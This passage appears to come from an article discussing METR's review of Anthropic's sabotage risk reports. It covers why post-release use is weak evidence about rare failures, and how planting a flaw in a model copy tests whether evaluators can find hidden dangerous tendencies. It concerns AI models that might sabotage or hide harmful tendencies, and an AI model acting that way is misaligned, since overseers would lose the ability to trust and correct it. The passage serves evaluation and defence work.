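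The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Such judgements can depend heavily on evidence that doesn't exist before release. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are useful evidence about frequent problems but weak evidence about rare ones.

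The argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous also weakens as models become more capable, so developers will increasingly need to show that their tests would find a dangerous tendency if one were there. Because they can copy and retrain models, they can check this by training a flaw into a copy and asking testers who don't know what it is to find it. A clean result on the real model means very little if the testers miss the planted flaw. It means more if they find it, although a flaw that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.
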